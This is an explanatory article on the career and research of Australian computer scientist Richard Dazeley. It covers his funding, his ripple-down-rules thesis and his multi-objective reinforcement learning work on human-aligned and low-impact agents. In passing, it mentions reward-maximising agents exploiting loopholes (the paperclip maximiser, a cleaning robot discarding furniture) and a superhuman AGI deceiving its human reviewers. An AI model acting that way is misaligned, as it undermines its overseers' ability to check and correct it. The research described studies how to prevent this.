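# Richard Dazeley's career: from knowledge acquisition research to professor of AI at Deakin University

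## What posts has Richard Dazeley held, and who has funded the research?

Richard Dazeley is an Australian computer scientist. He is a professor at Deakin University in Victoria and Deputy Head of its School of Information Technology. He mainly studies machines that learn by trial and error while pursuing several goals at once, and how this kind of learning can help keep AI systems in line with human interests. The title of his 2018 article with Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and two others is also its thesis, *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*.

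Dazeley's route into AI safety began with a doctorate on expert systems in Tasmania, followed by eleven years of teaching and administration at a regional university and then a move to Deakin. Most of the recorded funding for his research there has come from defence agencies. His career is a fair example of how AI safety research is done and funded outside the few laboratories and institutes in California and England that people usually associate with the field.

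A knowledge-based system, or expert system, is a program that reaches conclusions from rules or facts that human experts have supplied. For example, a specialist in a pathology laboratory might write the rule "if this hormone is high and that one is low, suspect an overactive thyroid", and the program then applies the rule to each new blood test. The hard part is getting the rules from the specialist, which researchers call knowledge acquisition.

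Reinforcement learning does not use the specialist's rules. *A Robust Approach for Continuous Interactive Actor-Critic Algorithms*, which Dazeley co-wrote with Millan-Arias, Fernandes and colleagues, describes an agent that learns a task by interacting with its environment. The agent, which may be a program or a robot, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. It repeats this many thousands of times and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. A typical use is controlling an industrial process.

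Dazeley usually uses "human alignment" for what others call the alignment problem, which is making an AI system's behaviour fit what people want and value. *Artificial intelligence for society*, Deakin University's outline of a minor, describes it more simply as designing AI systems that "prioritise human welfare". The difficulty is easy to see in reinforcement learning, because the agent pursues whatever the reward measures, and a single number seldom measures everything people care about. In a statement on *Richard Dazeley*, his page in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's directory of researchers, he wrote, "An autonomous car that behaves entirely safely will never go anywhere." Safety competes with getting to the destination, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the reward is a list of numbers, one for each goal, that decision at least stays visible.

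### From Hobart to Ballarat

Deakin University's staff profile, *Professor Richard Dazeley*, lists his appointments from March 1998, when he became a sessional lecturer and tutor in the School of Computing at the University of Tasmania in Hobart. He held the job until the end of 2005. Sessional staff in Australia teach on short contracts, often one semester at a time. Both of his degrees, a Bachelor of Computing and a doctorate on knowledge acquisition, are from the same university, but the profile doesn't give their dates.

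Dazeley then worked as a software developer at Ditech Solutions, also in Hobart, from January 2006 to May 2007, his only listed job outside a university.

In June 2007 Dazeley became a lecturer in Ballarat, a city in western Victoria. A lectureship is the usual continuing post for an early-career academic in Australia and combines teaching with research. Vamplew had taught computing at Tasmania until 2005 and then moved to Ballarat as a senior lecturer, according to Federation University's *Professor Peter Vamplew*. The two had therefore worked at the same university before, and their partnership produced most of Dazeley's later research.

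After four years of lecturing, Dazeley took on an administrative post, and he has held one ever since. From November 2011 to July 2014 he was Associate Dean for Learning and Teaching, responsible for the design and quality of courses. From August 2014 to June 2018 he was Head of Discipline for information technology. In an Australian university, that role generally involves managing the academics who teach a subject, which includes assigning classes, hiring staff and reviewing the degree.

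Deakin's profile lists "Federation University" as Dazeley's employer for all eleven years, which is slightly wrong. Federation University's *2014 Annual Report* (2015) dates the institution to 1 January 2014, when the University of Ballarat and Monash University's Gippsland campus merged. Dazeley therefore held his lectureship, and about the first two years of his associate deanship, at the University of Ballarat. His job didn't change with the name, but his papers from those years list Ballarat.

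### At Deakin

Dazeley started at Deakin in July 2018 as Course Director of the Bachelor of Computer Science, responsible for the whole degree, mainly its content and structure. In March 2020 he moved to the Master of Applied Artificial Intelligence, which he directed until May 2021. From January 2021 to June 2022 he was Associate Head of School for Research, the first of these posts to focus on research rather than teaching. Since 30 June 2022 he has been Deputy Head of School, a role in which he helps run the school and stands in for its head.

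Dazeley was Interim Head of the school in early 2023. Deakin University (2023) announced on 18 January that he would serve until Trina Myers took over on 28 March, succeeding John Yearwood. The dated list does not include this post.

The dates in the profile's prose biography differ from those in the list next to it. In the biography, Dazeley was Associate Head of School for Research and director of both courses "between 2018-2023". In the list, the last of those posts ended on 3 June 2022, and no two of them cover the same dates. The list is more reliable because it has exact days and because Dazeley is already the Deputy Head in the January 2023 announcement, which fits the list but is hard to reconcile with the biography. The biography's dates appear to be rounded, including those for Ballarat, where it gives "2007-2018" for two offices that Dazeley held only from late 2011.

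The date of Dazeley's promotion to professor is not in these records, because the list includes offices but not academic ranks. He is listed as Associate Professor in Computer Science in an undated staff list for the Machine Intelligence Lab on a Deakin University blog, and his title is "Professor" in the January 2023 announcement. The promotion must therefore fall between July 2018 and January 2023.

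Besides the school post, Dazeley now leads that lab and a research programme on explainable, human-aligned autonomous systems. Outside the university, he co-leads the Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Collective (ARAAC), a research group with members at several universities. He also belongs to the Future of Life Institute's community of researchers who study existential risk from AI.

### Teaching

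For much of his career, Dazeley won prizes for teaching. The biggest came in Sydney on 1 December 2016, when the Australian Computer Society named him its ICT (information and communications technology) Educator of the Year after a nine-month national process. The other finalists taught at Monash, Western Sydney and Curtin, all much larger universities than Federation. In 2017 he was nominated for the equivalent international award from the South-East Asia Regional Computer Confederation. Deakin University also lists service awards in 2011 and 2014 and a teaching and learning award in 2019, but none of the five entries is a research prize.

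Dazeley's staff profile describes him as "a nationally leading ICT Curriculum Designer". According to the profile, he consulted on the Australian national curriculum for primary and secondary schools, worked with the Computer Society and industry on national standards, and advised several other universities on new courses. The profile names no documents, so it's hard to tell how much of any curriculum is his, but the award and the posts he held from 2011 to 2021 make the description plausible.

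At Deakin University, Dazeley's teaching has moved closer to his research. Of the six units that Deakin lists under his name, four are standard computing subjects: introductory programming, data structures and algorithms, data mining, and machine learning. The other two, Reinforcement Learning and Human Aligned Artificial Intelligence, roughly match the two halves of his research. Both appear on Deakin's *S736 2025 T3 coursemap*, a study plan for the master's degree he once directed. Students in the shorter Graduate Certificate of Artificial Intelligence must pass two of three core units, one of which is Human Aligned Artificial Intelligence, according to Deakin's *S536 2025 T1 coursemap*.

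### The money

Deakin University lists seven grants and research contracts for Dazeley, all since the move there.

| Project | Dates | Funder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling Force Effectiveness Modelling and Assessment Methods | March 2019 – December 2021 | Defence Science and Technology Group | $295,394 |
| Modeling Adversary Intent Using Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning | December 2020 – June 2021 | Defence Science and Technology Organisation | $53,728 |
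| Multi-agent framework for human-machine teams | February 2021 – January 2024 | Defence Science and Technology Organisation | $151,243 |
| Application of Generic Actual Argument Model to represent complex decisions and generate narratives | May – November 2022 | Department of Defence | $30,000 |
| AI Apology | February 2023 – March 2026 | CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | $30,000 |
| Empowering Agents with Human Feedback | September 2023 – September 2025 | Asian Office of Aerospace Research and Development | $529,864 |
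| Intelligent Table Tennis Match Analysis | October 2023 – April 2027 | Table Tennis Australia | $62,500 |

The total is about $1.15 million, and about $1.06 million of it, or 92%, is defence money. (The Defence Science and Technology Organisation is just the older name of the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence.)

Nearly half of the total comes from the Asian Office of Aerospace Research and Development, the Tokyo branch of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). According to AFOSR's *Worldwide Offices*, the branch searches a region that includes Australia for fundamental research relevant to the US Air Force's needs, and its program managers accept proposals from university scientists there. By this list, Dazeley's defence funding is split almost equally between Australia and the United States, at about $530,000 each.

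Three of the four Australian defence items are contract research, in which the client pays for an answer to its own question. The American item is instead a grant, for work on how a learning agent can use both explicit and implicit signals from people. Explicit signals are usually something like a rating or a correction, while implicit signals are those a person gives unintentionally, such as a facial expression. This work is much closer to human alignment than to weapons, regardless of how the Air Force hopes to use it later.

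The $1.15 million is not a measure of Dazeley's own research budget. An older version of the profile, also from Deakin University, names the investigators on the first five projects. The largest, on force effectiveness, had five investigators, with Vicky Mak listed first and Dazeley fourth. Dazeley is listed first on the other four, which total only about $265,000. The Machine Learning for Decision Support (MLDS) Group's *Grants & Awards*, a page from another research group in the same school, lists Bahareh Nakisa as leader of the American grant and gives a different sum, 471,571 Australian dollars. Exchange rates may explain some of the gap, since the group records two other grants from the same office in US dollars. If the lower sum is right, the defence share hardly changes.

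Two of the sums in the table are also smaller than the full funding for their projects, probably because Deakin counts only the money it received. Deakin lists $53,728 for the work on adversary intent, while Federation University lists $97,431. For the work on human-machine teams, Deakin lists $151,243 and Federation lists $367,875 under a slightly different title. Federation's entry for this second project names AFOSR as a joint funder with the Australian defence scientists. The US Air Force therefore helped fund two of the seven projects, and the even split between the countries probably results from how the funding was recorded.

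Deakin's list omits four awards that Federation's page shows with Dazeley among the investigators, presumably because the money went to Ballarat. Australian defence funded two of them, with $45,000 for a scholarship project on adversarial games that began in 2017 and $20,000 in 2020 for work on agents with multiple and uncertain objectives. The other two, worth $139,000 together, came from charitable funders, chiefly Founders Pledge, for work with ARAAC members, which Federation University reported in *Improving the safety of advanced AI systems* (2024). Including these four awards lowers the defence share from 92% to about 83%. The two charitable awards are the only ones of the eleven with "AI safety" in their titles.

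## What did the doctoral research on ripple-down rules find?

Dazeley's doctoral thesis, *To The Knowledge Frontier and Beyond* (March 2006), deals with two weaknesses of expert systems. An expert system contains only the knowledge that an expert managed to put into words, and it can't detect when a case lies outside that knowledge. To address these weaknesses, Dazeley combined the expert's rules with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. He found that the network could learn information that experts have trouble providing, though the main experiments used computer programs in place of human experts.

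Byeong-Ho Kang supervised the thesis at the University of Tasmania, and Vamplew was one of its readers. Kang's own 1996 doctorate at the University of New South Wales was on the rule-building method that Dazeley later extended.

### Why rule bases are hard to maintain

Experts leave things out when they explain what they know. This was a problem for the many early builders of expert systems who treated knowledge as something an interviewer could extract from an expert and store in a program. For example, a pathologist might give the rule that high thyroid hormone with low TSH (the hormone that stimulates the thyroid) means an overactive thyroid. The rule is reasonable, but it is wrong for a patient who takes too many thyroid hormone tablets. The pathologist knows this and would say so if such a patient came up, but may not think to mention it otherwise.

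In 1988, Paul Compton, an Australian computer scientist, and a colleague named Jansen argued that when experts explain a conclusion, they justify it rather than report how they reached it. The justification depends on the case in front of them and on what they are comparing it with. This view is part of a wider position, which Dazeley calls situation cognition, that people generate knowledge at the moment they use it. If that is right, no interviewer can collect a complete set of rules at the start, and the expert must keep correcting the system for as long as it runs.

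An ordinary rule base is hard to correct because its rules interact. A change that corrects the conclusion for one patient can alter the conclusions for hundreds of earlier patients, and it gets harder to see which ones as the rule base grows.

### Ripple-down rules, case by case

Compton's answer was ripple-down rules (RDR), in which nobody ever edits an old rule. The expert only adds exceptions. In the thyroid example, the system might start with a single rule, and after two mistakes it would look like this:

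```
Rule 1: if thyroid hormone is high and TSH is low, then overactive thyroid
    except Rule 2: if the patient takes thyroid hormone, then dose too high
        except Rule 3: if the patient has had thyroid cancer, then dose as intended
```

The pathologist added Rule 2 after disagreeing with the system's conclusion that a patient had an overactive thyroid. The system had kept the case that prompted Rule 1, which RDR researchers call a cornerstone case, and it listed the differences between that case and the new one. The pathologist picked the difference that mattered, the tablets, and supplied the right conclusion. Rule 3 came later, from the case of a patient whose doctors were deliberately giving a high dose to keep a cancer from returning.

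Rule 2 can fire only on a case that has already satisfied Rule 1, so it doesn't affect a patient who takes the tablets and has normal hormone levels. The original patient took no tablets and therefore keeps the original conclusion. The pathologist can make the correction in about a minute, without a specialist programmer or any knowledge of the rest of the rule base. In the early 1990s, pathologists used this method to maintain PEIRS, a system for interpreting chemical pathology reports.

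The method has two drawbacks. An exception applies only where the expert put it, so the expert may have to enter the same knowledge several times under different rules. The expert also has to notice the system's mistakes, which means checking its conclusions indefinitely.

In plain RDR, each rule has one branch for cases that satisfy it and another for cases that don't, so a case follows a single path and gets a single conclusion. This is awkward for a patient with both an overactive thyroid and anaemia. Multiple Classification Ripple-Down Rules (MCRDR), the version Kang developed with Compton, drops the branch for failed cases and lets each rule have any number of exceptions. A case starts at a root rule that is always true, then passes to every rule below it that the case satisfies, and on to any exceptions to those rules that it also satisfies. A rule gives its own conclusion only if none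 of its exceptions apply. The patient gets both diagnoses, each explained by its own chain of rules.

Adding a rule takes more care in MCRDR, because a new rule may apply to several stored cases. For example, the pathologist might want to add "if haemoglobin is low, then iron deficiency" when the system has a stored case of a patient whose haemoglobin was low because of kidney disease. The system shows the pathologist that case, and the pathologist adds a condition to the rule, perhaps that the patient's iron stores are low. This repeats until the new rule excludes every cornerstone case that could otherwise reach it.

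### What Dazeley thought the rules missed

Both versions of RDR record some context, namely the sequence of rules a case passed through before it reached its conclusion. Dazeley objected that this context is static, because the expert fixes it when writing the rule and it doesn't change until somebody adds another. In *Generalising Symbolic Knowledge in Online Classification and Prediction*, a later paper that presents the method briefly, Dazeley and Kang made the same objection to two other ways of organising expert knowledge, repertory grids and formal concept analysis. They argued that all three assume the context is known in advance.

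Dazeley wanted a system that could also handle context that is hidden, because nobody has stated it, or dynamic, because it changes. For example, an email program might correctly label a message "from a client" and "invoice". Neither label alone matters much to the recipient, but they may open a message with both labels first, at least until somebody else takes over the billing. No one would think to write that rule, and although neural networks are good at finding such combinations, they usually need many examples, and an expert can't simply tell them a fact.

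The thesis calls its philosophical position Intermediate Situation Cognition. In Dazeley's terms, RDR is a weak form of situation cognition, in which knowledge depends on context but the context is fixed in advance. The intermediate position keeps the expert's rules and adds context that the system works out later from experience. Dazeley and Kang (2008) developed this philosophy in *Minds and Machines*. Their article is about an area of human reasoning that psychologists and sociologists call the "process of practice". They argued that neither rule-based systems nor neural networks had done much to explain it, and that the lack of any model of it contributes significantly to brittleness, the tendency of expert systems to fail on cases beyond their knowledge.

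The philosophical claim is harder to support than the engineering. Dazeley and Kang wrote that patterns among an expert's rules exist because the expert connects the conclusions, consciously or not. Some patterns surely arise that way, but others will come from the cases themselves, because certain conditions tend to occur together whether or not any expert has linked them. A network trained on the results cannot distinguish the two kinds of pattern, though this may not matter in practice.

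### Rated MCRDR

The research produced Rated MCRDR (RM), which runs an ordinary MCRDR rule base and feeds the pattern of rules that fired into a neural network. For each case, the user gets the usual list of conclusions and one or more numbers from the network.

Dazeley and Kang illustrated this with a system that files documents and rates their importance. A document contains the words a, b, b, a, c, f and i, which the system reduces to five distinct words. Rules 1, 5 and 8 then give the conclusions Z, Y and U, which determine where to file the document. Each rule has its own input to the network, so only those three inputs switch on. The network produces a single value, 0.126, which rates the document's importance.

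They tried two ways of turning rules into inputs. One switches on an input for every rule that fired, and the other only for the last rule on each path. For the thyroid patient on too high a dose, the first would switch on the inputs for Rules 1 and 2, and the second only the input for Rule 2.

The rules and the network learn separately. The expert corrects the rules exactly as before, while the network learns from feedback on the numbers it outputs. This feedback can come from people's ordinary behaviour. Dazeley and Kang suggested that in an email program, the network's reward could depend on the order in which the user reads messages, or on whether the user prints, saves, answers, forwards or deletes them.

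The growing rule base was the difficult part. A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs, and adding one changes the sums inside it, so a new rule could damage what the network had already learned. Dazeley and Kang tried several techniques and chose the one they found most stable.

A network of this sort passes its inputs to a middle layer of "hidden" nodes, which respond to combinations of inputs, and from there to the outputs. When the expert adds a rule, RM adds an input and sets its connections to the existing hidden nodes to zero, so those nodes respond as before at first. RM also adds hidden nodes when needed to keep about half as many as there are inputs. The new nodes' connections to the outputs start at zero, but their connections from the inputs start at random values, because the nodes couldn't learn if both sets were zero. RM also connects the new input directly to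 each output, and these shortcut connections make the whole of the immediate correction.

RM calculates the weight on the shortcut in one step instead of learning it gradually:

w = (ζ / m) × (s* − s)

Here s is the weighted sum that the output node currently receives, s* is the sum that would have given the correct output, m is the number of new features that the expert's correction introduced, and ζ (zeta) is a setting between 0 and 1. The method finds s* by working backwards from the correct output through the function that squeezes the sum into the range from −0.5 to 0.5. If the correct output is t and the function has its standard steepness, s* is ln((0.5 + t) / (0.5 − t)).

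In the paper's example, the sum is 3.0, which gives an output close to the maximum, but the right output is −0.358. The sum needed to produce that output is s* = −1.8. With one new rule and ζ at 1, the new weight is −1.8 − 3.0 = −4.8, and the network will then give exactly the right output for an identical case. If the expert had added two rules for the case, each would get a weight of −2.4.

This lets the network incorporate a correction as quickly as the rule base does. It also makes the strong assumption, from a single case, that the new rule accounts for the entire error. Dazeley and Kang found that a partial step, with ζ below 1, worked better in some situations. Ordinary training can then adjust the weights as more cases come in.

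### The experiments

Dazeley and Kang wanted to show that RM learns as fast as MCRDR and generalises as well as a neural network, so their classification tests compared it with both. They put each dataset into ten random orders, divided it into fifty blocks and gave each system one block at a time, recording its performance after every block. A method that needs thousands of examples does badly in the early blocks of such a test, even if it does well by the end.

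In a second group of tests, they had RM predict a number instead of a category and compared it only with a neural network. They repeated the fifty-block procedure, this time measuring how far each prediction fell from the correct value. They also set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing and trained the systems on the other nine tenths, then on eight tenths, and so on down to one tenth. A method that generalises well should lose little accuracy as the training data shrink.

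They concluded that RM "learns quickly and is still able to generalise effectively", and that it can learn information which experts find hard to provide. The tests are well suited to the first claim but much less convincing on the second.

Dazeley and Kang used three programs as simulated experts, as most RDR researchers do. Building a rule base by hand means looking at a great many cases, and a person would have had to start again for each of the ten orderings. One of the programs used C4.5, a standard program that builds a decision tree from data. When the system listed the differences between a new case and a stored one, the simulated expert used its own knowledge base to pick the important ones.

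A simulated expert has all its knowledge from the start and applies it consistently. According to Compton and Dazeley, human experts do not, which is why RDR exists. The experiments are therefore good evidence that RM can take rules one at a time and learn from the patterns they form, but weak evidence that it recovers what a person knows and can't say, because the tests used no human experts. Dazeley and Kang acknowledged the general problem, calling evaluation one of the greatest difficulties in the field.

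The thesis also includes a trial on MonClassifier, a document classification system. This kind of trial is closer to everyday use than a test on a shuffled dataset, and more relevant to the document filing and email sorting that Dazeley had in mind.

### Knowing when to warn

The "knowledge frontier" of the thesis title is the boundary of a system's knowledge. An expert system normally gives its conclusion in the same way whether a case is routine or unlike anything its expert considered. Prudence analysis is meant to make the system warn the user when a case is of the unfamiliar kind. Two years before the thesis, Dazeley and Kang (2004) described an "error predicting" system in *Detecting the Knowledge Frontier*, a paper for a workshop in Auckland.

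Prudence matters particularly for ripple-down rules because the rules improve only when the expert notices a mistake. In the basic form of RM, the expert must still check the conclusions. With reliable warnings, the expert could check only the doubtful cases. RM is a natural candidate for providing these warnings because it processes each case through both the rules and the network. If the two reach different conclusions, the case is worth checking.

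In his thesis, Dazeley judges prudence by both the errors a system catches and the false warnings it gives, because neither figure is useful alone. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. If it warns about every case, it catches all 50 errors but saves the expert no work. If it never warns, it is right not to warn in 95% of cases but catches no errors. If it warns about 100 cases, 40 of them real errors, the expert has 90% fewer cases to check but ten errors get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on the work, since ten wrong pathology reports could do far more harm than ten misfiled documents. Missed errors also have a lasting effect under RDR, because the expert never adds the exceptions that would have corrected them.

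### The work at Ballarat

Dazeley continued this research after he moved to Ballarat in 2007. One practical obstacle was that RDR researchers generally wrote their own versions of the software and companies didn't release theirs, so people kept rewriting the same code. In 2010 Dazeley, Vamplew and two co-workers announced the first release of the Ballarat Incremental Knowledge Engine, an open-source platform for existing and future kinds of RDR. They hoped it would also bring the method to people outside the small group that already used it.

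Prudence analysis lasted longer as a research topic. In *Evaluating accuracy in prudence analysis for cyber security*, Maruatona, Vamplew and colleagues (2017), including Dazeley, applied it to cyber security, where unfamiliar cases are a constant problem because attackers have good reason to try new methods. By then there were two main approaches. Attribute-based prudence looks at the details of the case, and might warn that a hormone level is far above any the system has met before. Structural prudence, which includes RM, looks at the rules the case triggers, and might warn that they form an unusual combination.

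A case can be strange in one respect and normal in the other, so there was good reason to try using both approaches. The same four researchers did so the next year in a short paper, *Rapid anomaly detection using integrated prudence analysis (IPA)* (Maruatona, Vamplew and colleagues, 2018). They tested three prudence methods on public datasets and found that combining the two approaches gave a net improvement in accuracy. "Net" suggests that the gain was not uniform, as expected when a system has two reasons to warn and may raise more false alarms.

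Dazeley's Deakin University staff profile still lists knowledge acquisition and prudence analysis among his interests, below reinforcement learning, and his group has used ripple-down rules again in its work on giving advice to learning agents. The connection goes back to his thesis, whose abstract names reinforcement learning as a possible use for Rated MCRDR (RM). The network in RM already learns from a kind of reward, such as whether a user answers or deletes an email, but it only rates the current case and doesn't choose actions as a reinforcement learning agent does.

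## What has the collaboration with Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale produced?

Much of Dazeley's joint work with Vamplew and Foale concerns the idea that a learning agent should receive a separate reward for each thing people care about instead of a single total. The group first presented this as a technical point about reinforcement learning and later developed it into an argument about AI safety.

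Dazeley and Vamplew, who knew each other from Tasmania, were publishing on the subject together by 2008. Foale, now an associate professor at Federation, was writing papers with them by 2017. Vamplew co-founded the Federation Learning Agents Group, which became ARAAC as it changed its focus and took in members from elsewhere, according to the biography for Vamplew's talk *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*. ARAAC's members come from Federation, Deakin and the University of New South Wales. The partnership continued after Dazeley moved to Deakin, and Federation lists Vamplew as co-supervisor of doctoral students at Deakin and New South Wales.

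### Why a weighted sum can miss the best compromise

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) keeps the rewards for different objectives separate. Designers of ordinary agents usually add them into a single number, or scalar. For example, they might subtract one point for every step, to encourage speed, and ten for every collision. Researchers call this scalarisation.

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, showed that this common technique has a basic flaw. Dazeley was the third of the four authors. Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three policies (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation). The policies earn (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), where the first number measures deliveries and the second measures safety. If deliveries get a weight of w and safety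 gets 1 − w, the totals are:

- 10w for the first policy
- 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4 for the second
- 10(1 − w) for the third

The first policy scores at least 5 when w is a half or more, and the third scores more than 5 when w is less than a half. The second, balanced policy always scores 4, so it never wins, whatever the weights. A different rule, which requires at least 3 for safety and then maximises deliveries, selects the balanced policy. The first policy fails the safety requirement, and the third makes no deliveries, while the balanced policy makes four.

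All three policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on the other. The balanced one loses because, on a graph, it lies below the straight line between the other two. If it had earned (6, 6), it would have won under equal weights. Vamplew and colleagues concluded that a MORL system should produce a set of policies approximating the Pareto front, the full range of such trade-offs, for somebody to choose from.

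### The survey and the practical guide

Dazeley was the fourth author of *A survey of multi-objective sequential decision-making* (2013), after Diederik Roijers, Vamplew and Shimon Whiteson. The survey classified the existing methods and explained when they are needed, which much of the earlier literature had left vague. The same four people made the case more briefly in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?* They accepted that a policy ultimately gives a user a single amount of utility, but argued that when the agent has to learn, it may be impossible, infeasible or undesirable to express that utility as one reward. For instance, users may not know their preferences yet, or may be unable to state them before they see the options.

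The later practical guide, by Hayes and Rădulescu (2022) with Dazeley among many co-authors, was for people who want to apply these methods. One of its examples is a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want to generate power while avoiding both floods and shortages of irrigation water. The guide also discusses a choice that is easy to overlook, between judging the average result and judging each run. If R is the list of totals from a run, u is the utility function and E means the average over many runs, the two criteria are:

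- scalarised expected return: u(E[R])
- expected scalarised return: E[u(R)]

Suppose the robot's owner cares only about the lower of the two scores. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the (10, 0) and (0, 10) policies averages (5, 5), so it gets 5 on the first criterion and beats the balanced policy's 4. It gets 0 on the second criterion, because it scores 0 on one objective every day. An owner who is worried about safety will normally want the second criterion, under which the balanced policy is best.

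### The turn to safety

In Federation University's *Safety in the spotlight as AI booms*, Vamplew said the group was already working on agents with several objectives around 2015, when an open letter from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others drew attention to the risks of AI. This work seemed a natural fit for safety because the more factors an agent has to respect, the less chance it has of finding a loophole in one of them. The group's main paper on safety was online in October 2017, so Federation University is slightly late in dating Vamplew's interest in the subject to 2018.

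In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues examined the many proposals for constraining AI, which draw on ethics, law or safety engineering. These proposals differ greatly, but all of them require a decision-maker to weigh factors that can conflict. The researchers showed that such frameworks can be expressed as utility functions. They then argued that the usual approach in AI, maximising the expected value of one utility, gives too little support for this kind of decision. They proposed keeping the utilities in a list and choosing actions by a non-linear rule, such as one that sets a minimum for safety.

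In this form, the argument covers how a decision is structured, but not which values should go on the list or who chooses them. It helped the group gain recognition, and in 2022 Vamplew and Dazeley became the first Australian members of the Future of Life Institute's community.

### Agents that put things back

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues published the first detailed test in 2021, in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. A low-impact agent does its job while disturbing its surroundings as little as possible. Vamplew's usual example is a cleaning robot that shouldn't throw the furniture out of the window to make vacuuming easier, but may move a chair if it puts the chair back.

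The method gives every state of the world a score, called a potential, that falls as the world departs from its starting state. The agent's second reward is the change in potential at each step. The agent might lose one point for moving the chair and regain it by returning the chair, for a total of zero. Designers don't have to write a specific rule about chairs. When choosing actions, the agent first keeps its impact within an acceptable threshold, then does the main task as well as possible.

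Dazeley's part in joint work is often hard to see, but the paper records who did what. Vamplew wrote the software, ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text. Dazeley contributed to the idea and the method, and edited the draft.

The researchers built small grid worlds in which the agent's reward left out something the designer wanted. In Doors, the shortest route takes six moves but leaves doors open. Closing them brings the total to eight, and a detour takes ten. In Sokoban, the quick route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, from which it can't be retrieved. In the two Bottles worlds, an agent carrying two bottles sometimes drops one, which it can pick up again in only one of the worlds.

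Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) reran slightly modified versions of these tests in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. They compared the best agent from 2021 with one that adds the two rewards, and scored both on what the designer actually wanted. The check was not fully independent, because Benjamin Smith has also written with Vamplew's group. The figures are averages over 5,000 practice episodes and 100 repetitions, and higher is better.

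| Test | Threshold agent | Plain sum | Sum with impact reward × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.86 |
| Doors | 3.87 | −0.47 | 3.95 |

With both rewards at their original size, the threshold agent is far better in Sokoban and clearly better in Doors. But the last column is awkward for the group's argument, because once the impact reward counts a hundred times as much, the plain sum does at least as well as the original threshold agent in all four worlds. These tests therefore contain no case like the robot's (4, 4), where every weighting fails. They support the more modest point that good weights can be hard to find. In Sokoban, multiplying the impact reward by ten instead of a hundred still gives −14.95. The group had also reported that for some problems, finding a safe policy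 took much more tuning with a single reward.

Thresholds also need tuning, and Smith and colleagues pointed out that a designer may not know the right one in advance. A threshold agent can also be insensitive to changes on either side of its threshold. They tried a smooth function that magnifies losses and shrinks gains, so that a gain of 3 counts as about 1.4 and a loss of 3 as about −19. At the original settings, an agent using this function scored 6.54 with breakable bottles, against 1.81 for the threshold agent, but it failed in Sokoban, scoring −10.29. After training, the best of their new functions performed about as well as the threshold agent, so the differences mostly reflect mistakes made while learning.

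The 2021 experiments also exposed a weakness in MORL. An agent only estimates what its actions will earn, so a tiny error near a threshold can change its choice. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, including Foale and Dazeley, examine sensitivity to overestimates and a second problem they call value function interference. Suppose a user cares only about the lower of two scores, and an action leads sometimes to (9, 3) and sometimes to (3, 9). The agent may learn the average, (6, 6), and value the action at 6, although the lower score is 3 in every run.

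### The reply to "Reward is Enough"

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind, argued in "Reward is Enough" that maximising reward could account for all intelligence and lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They imagined an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, build tools, persuade people to help and eventually start a company.

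In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues noted how closely this resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. The reply had twelve authors, with Dazeley and Foale last, and came out in a journal in 2022. They agreed that a single reward could produce knowledge, imitation and the beginnings of language, but did not think it was enough for richer abilities, such as persuading someone today without losing that person's trust. They also thought it too dangerous a basis for AGI in any case.

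One objection was that the group had attacked a straw man, since the hypothesis as worded doesn't require the reward to be a single number. Dazeley, Vamplew and Foale answered it in a forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. The DeepMind paper defines reward as a scalar a few pages after stating the hypothesis. Sutton had also told the group after a talk they gave in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

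A better objection comes from biology. Evolution "rewards" only reproduction, yet it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company, so an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones. The twelve authors accepted that this could happen, but replied that such an agent would have to modify its own structure, and that designing in the objectives we already know about is more practical. This is sensible engineering advice, but by accepting the objection they gave up the claim that a single reward can't be enough in principle.

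The hardest objection is that a MORL agent also ends up with one number, because it has to rank its options before it can act. A designer could do the ranking outside the agent. For example, the delivery robot could get its points at the end of the day, and only if its safety score had reached 3. With this single reward, the robot would choose (4, 4). The forum post acknowledges this but lists three drawbacks. The robot learns slowly because it gets no feedback until evening. It still has to keep track of both running totals. If the owner raises the minimum to 5, it has to learn again from new rewards, whereas a MORL agent can learn policies for many utility functions at once and switch between them.

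The last of these is the group's strongest argument. Public attitudes change, sometimes quickly, and the group gives climate change, animal rights and public health as examples. The group also wants people to review what a deployed agent does and adjust its priorities, which is easier when the trade-offs are explicit. However, MORL generally takes more computing, and more still as objectives are added. The group also acknowledges that a superhuman AGI might deceive its reviewers or be too complex for them to understand.

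One forum commenter doubted that any of this was interesting and asked for an example that wasn't an obvious consequence of splitting the reward into several channels. Vamplew replied that reinforcement learning may not be the best route to AGI, but that DeepMind would probably take it, so it should be done with several objectives. As an example, he suggested encoding several ethical systems as rules, treating each as an objective, and having the agent look for a compromise when they disagree. This is a real use of the method, but arguably still an obvious one. Another commenter liked the approach but wanted to stop relying purely on reward maximisation.

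### A cost that appeared later

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, an April 2026 note by Vamplew and Foale, identified a practical drawback that earlier work had missed. Dazeley is not an author of the note.

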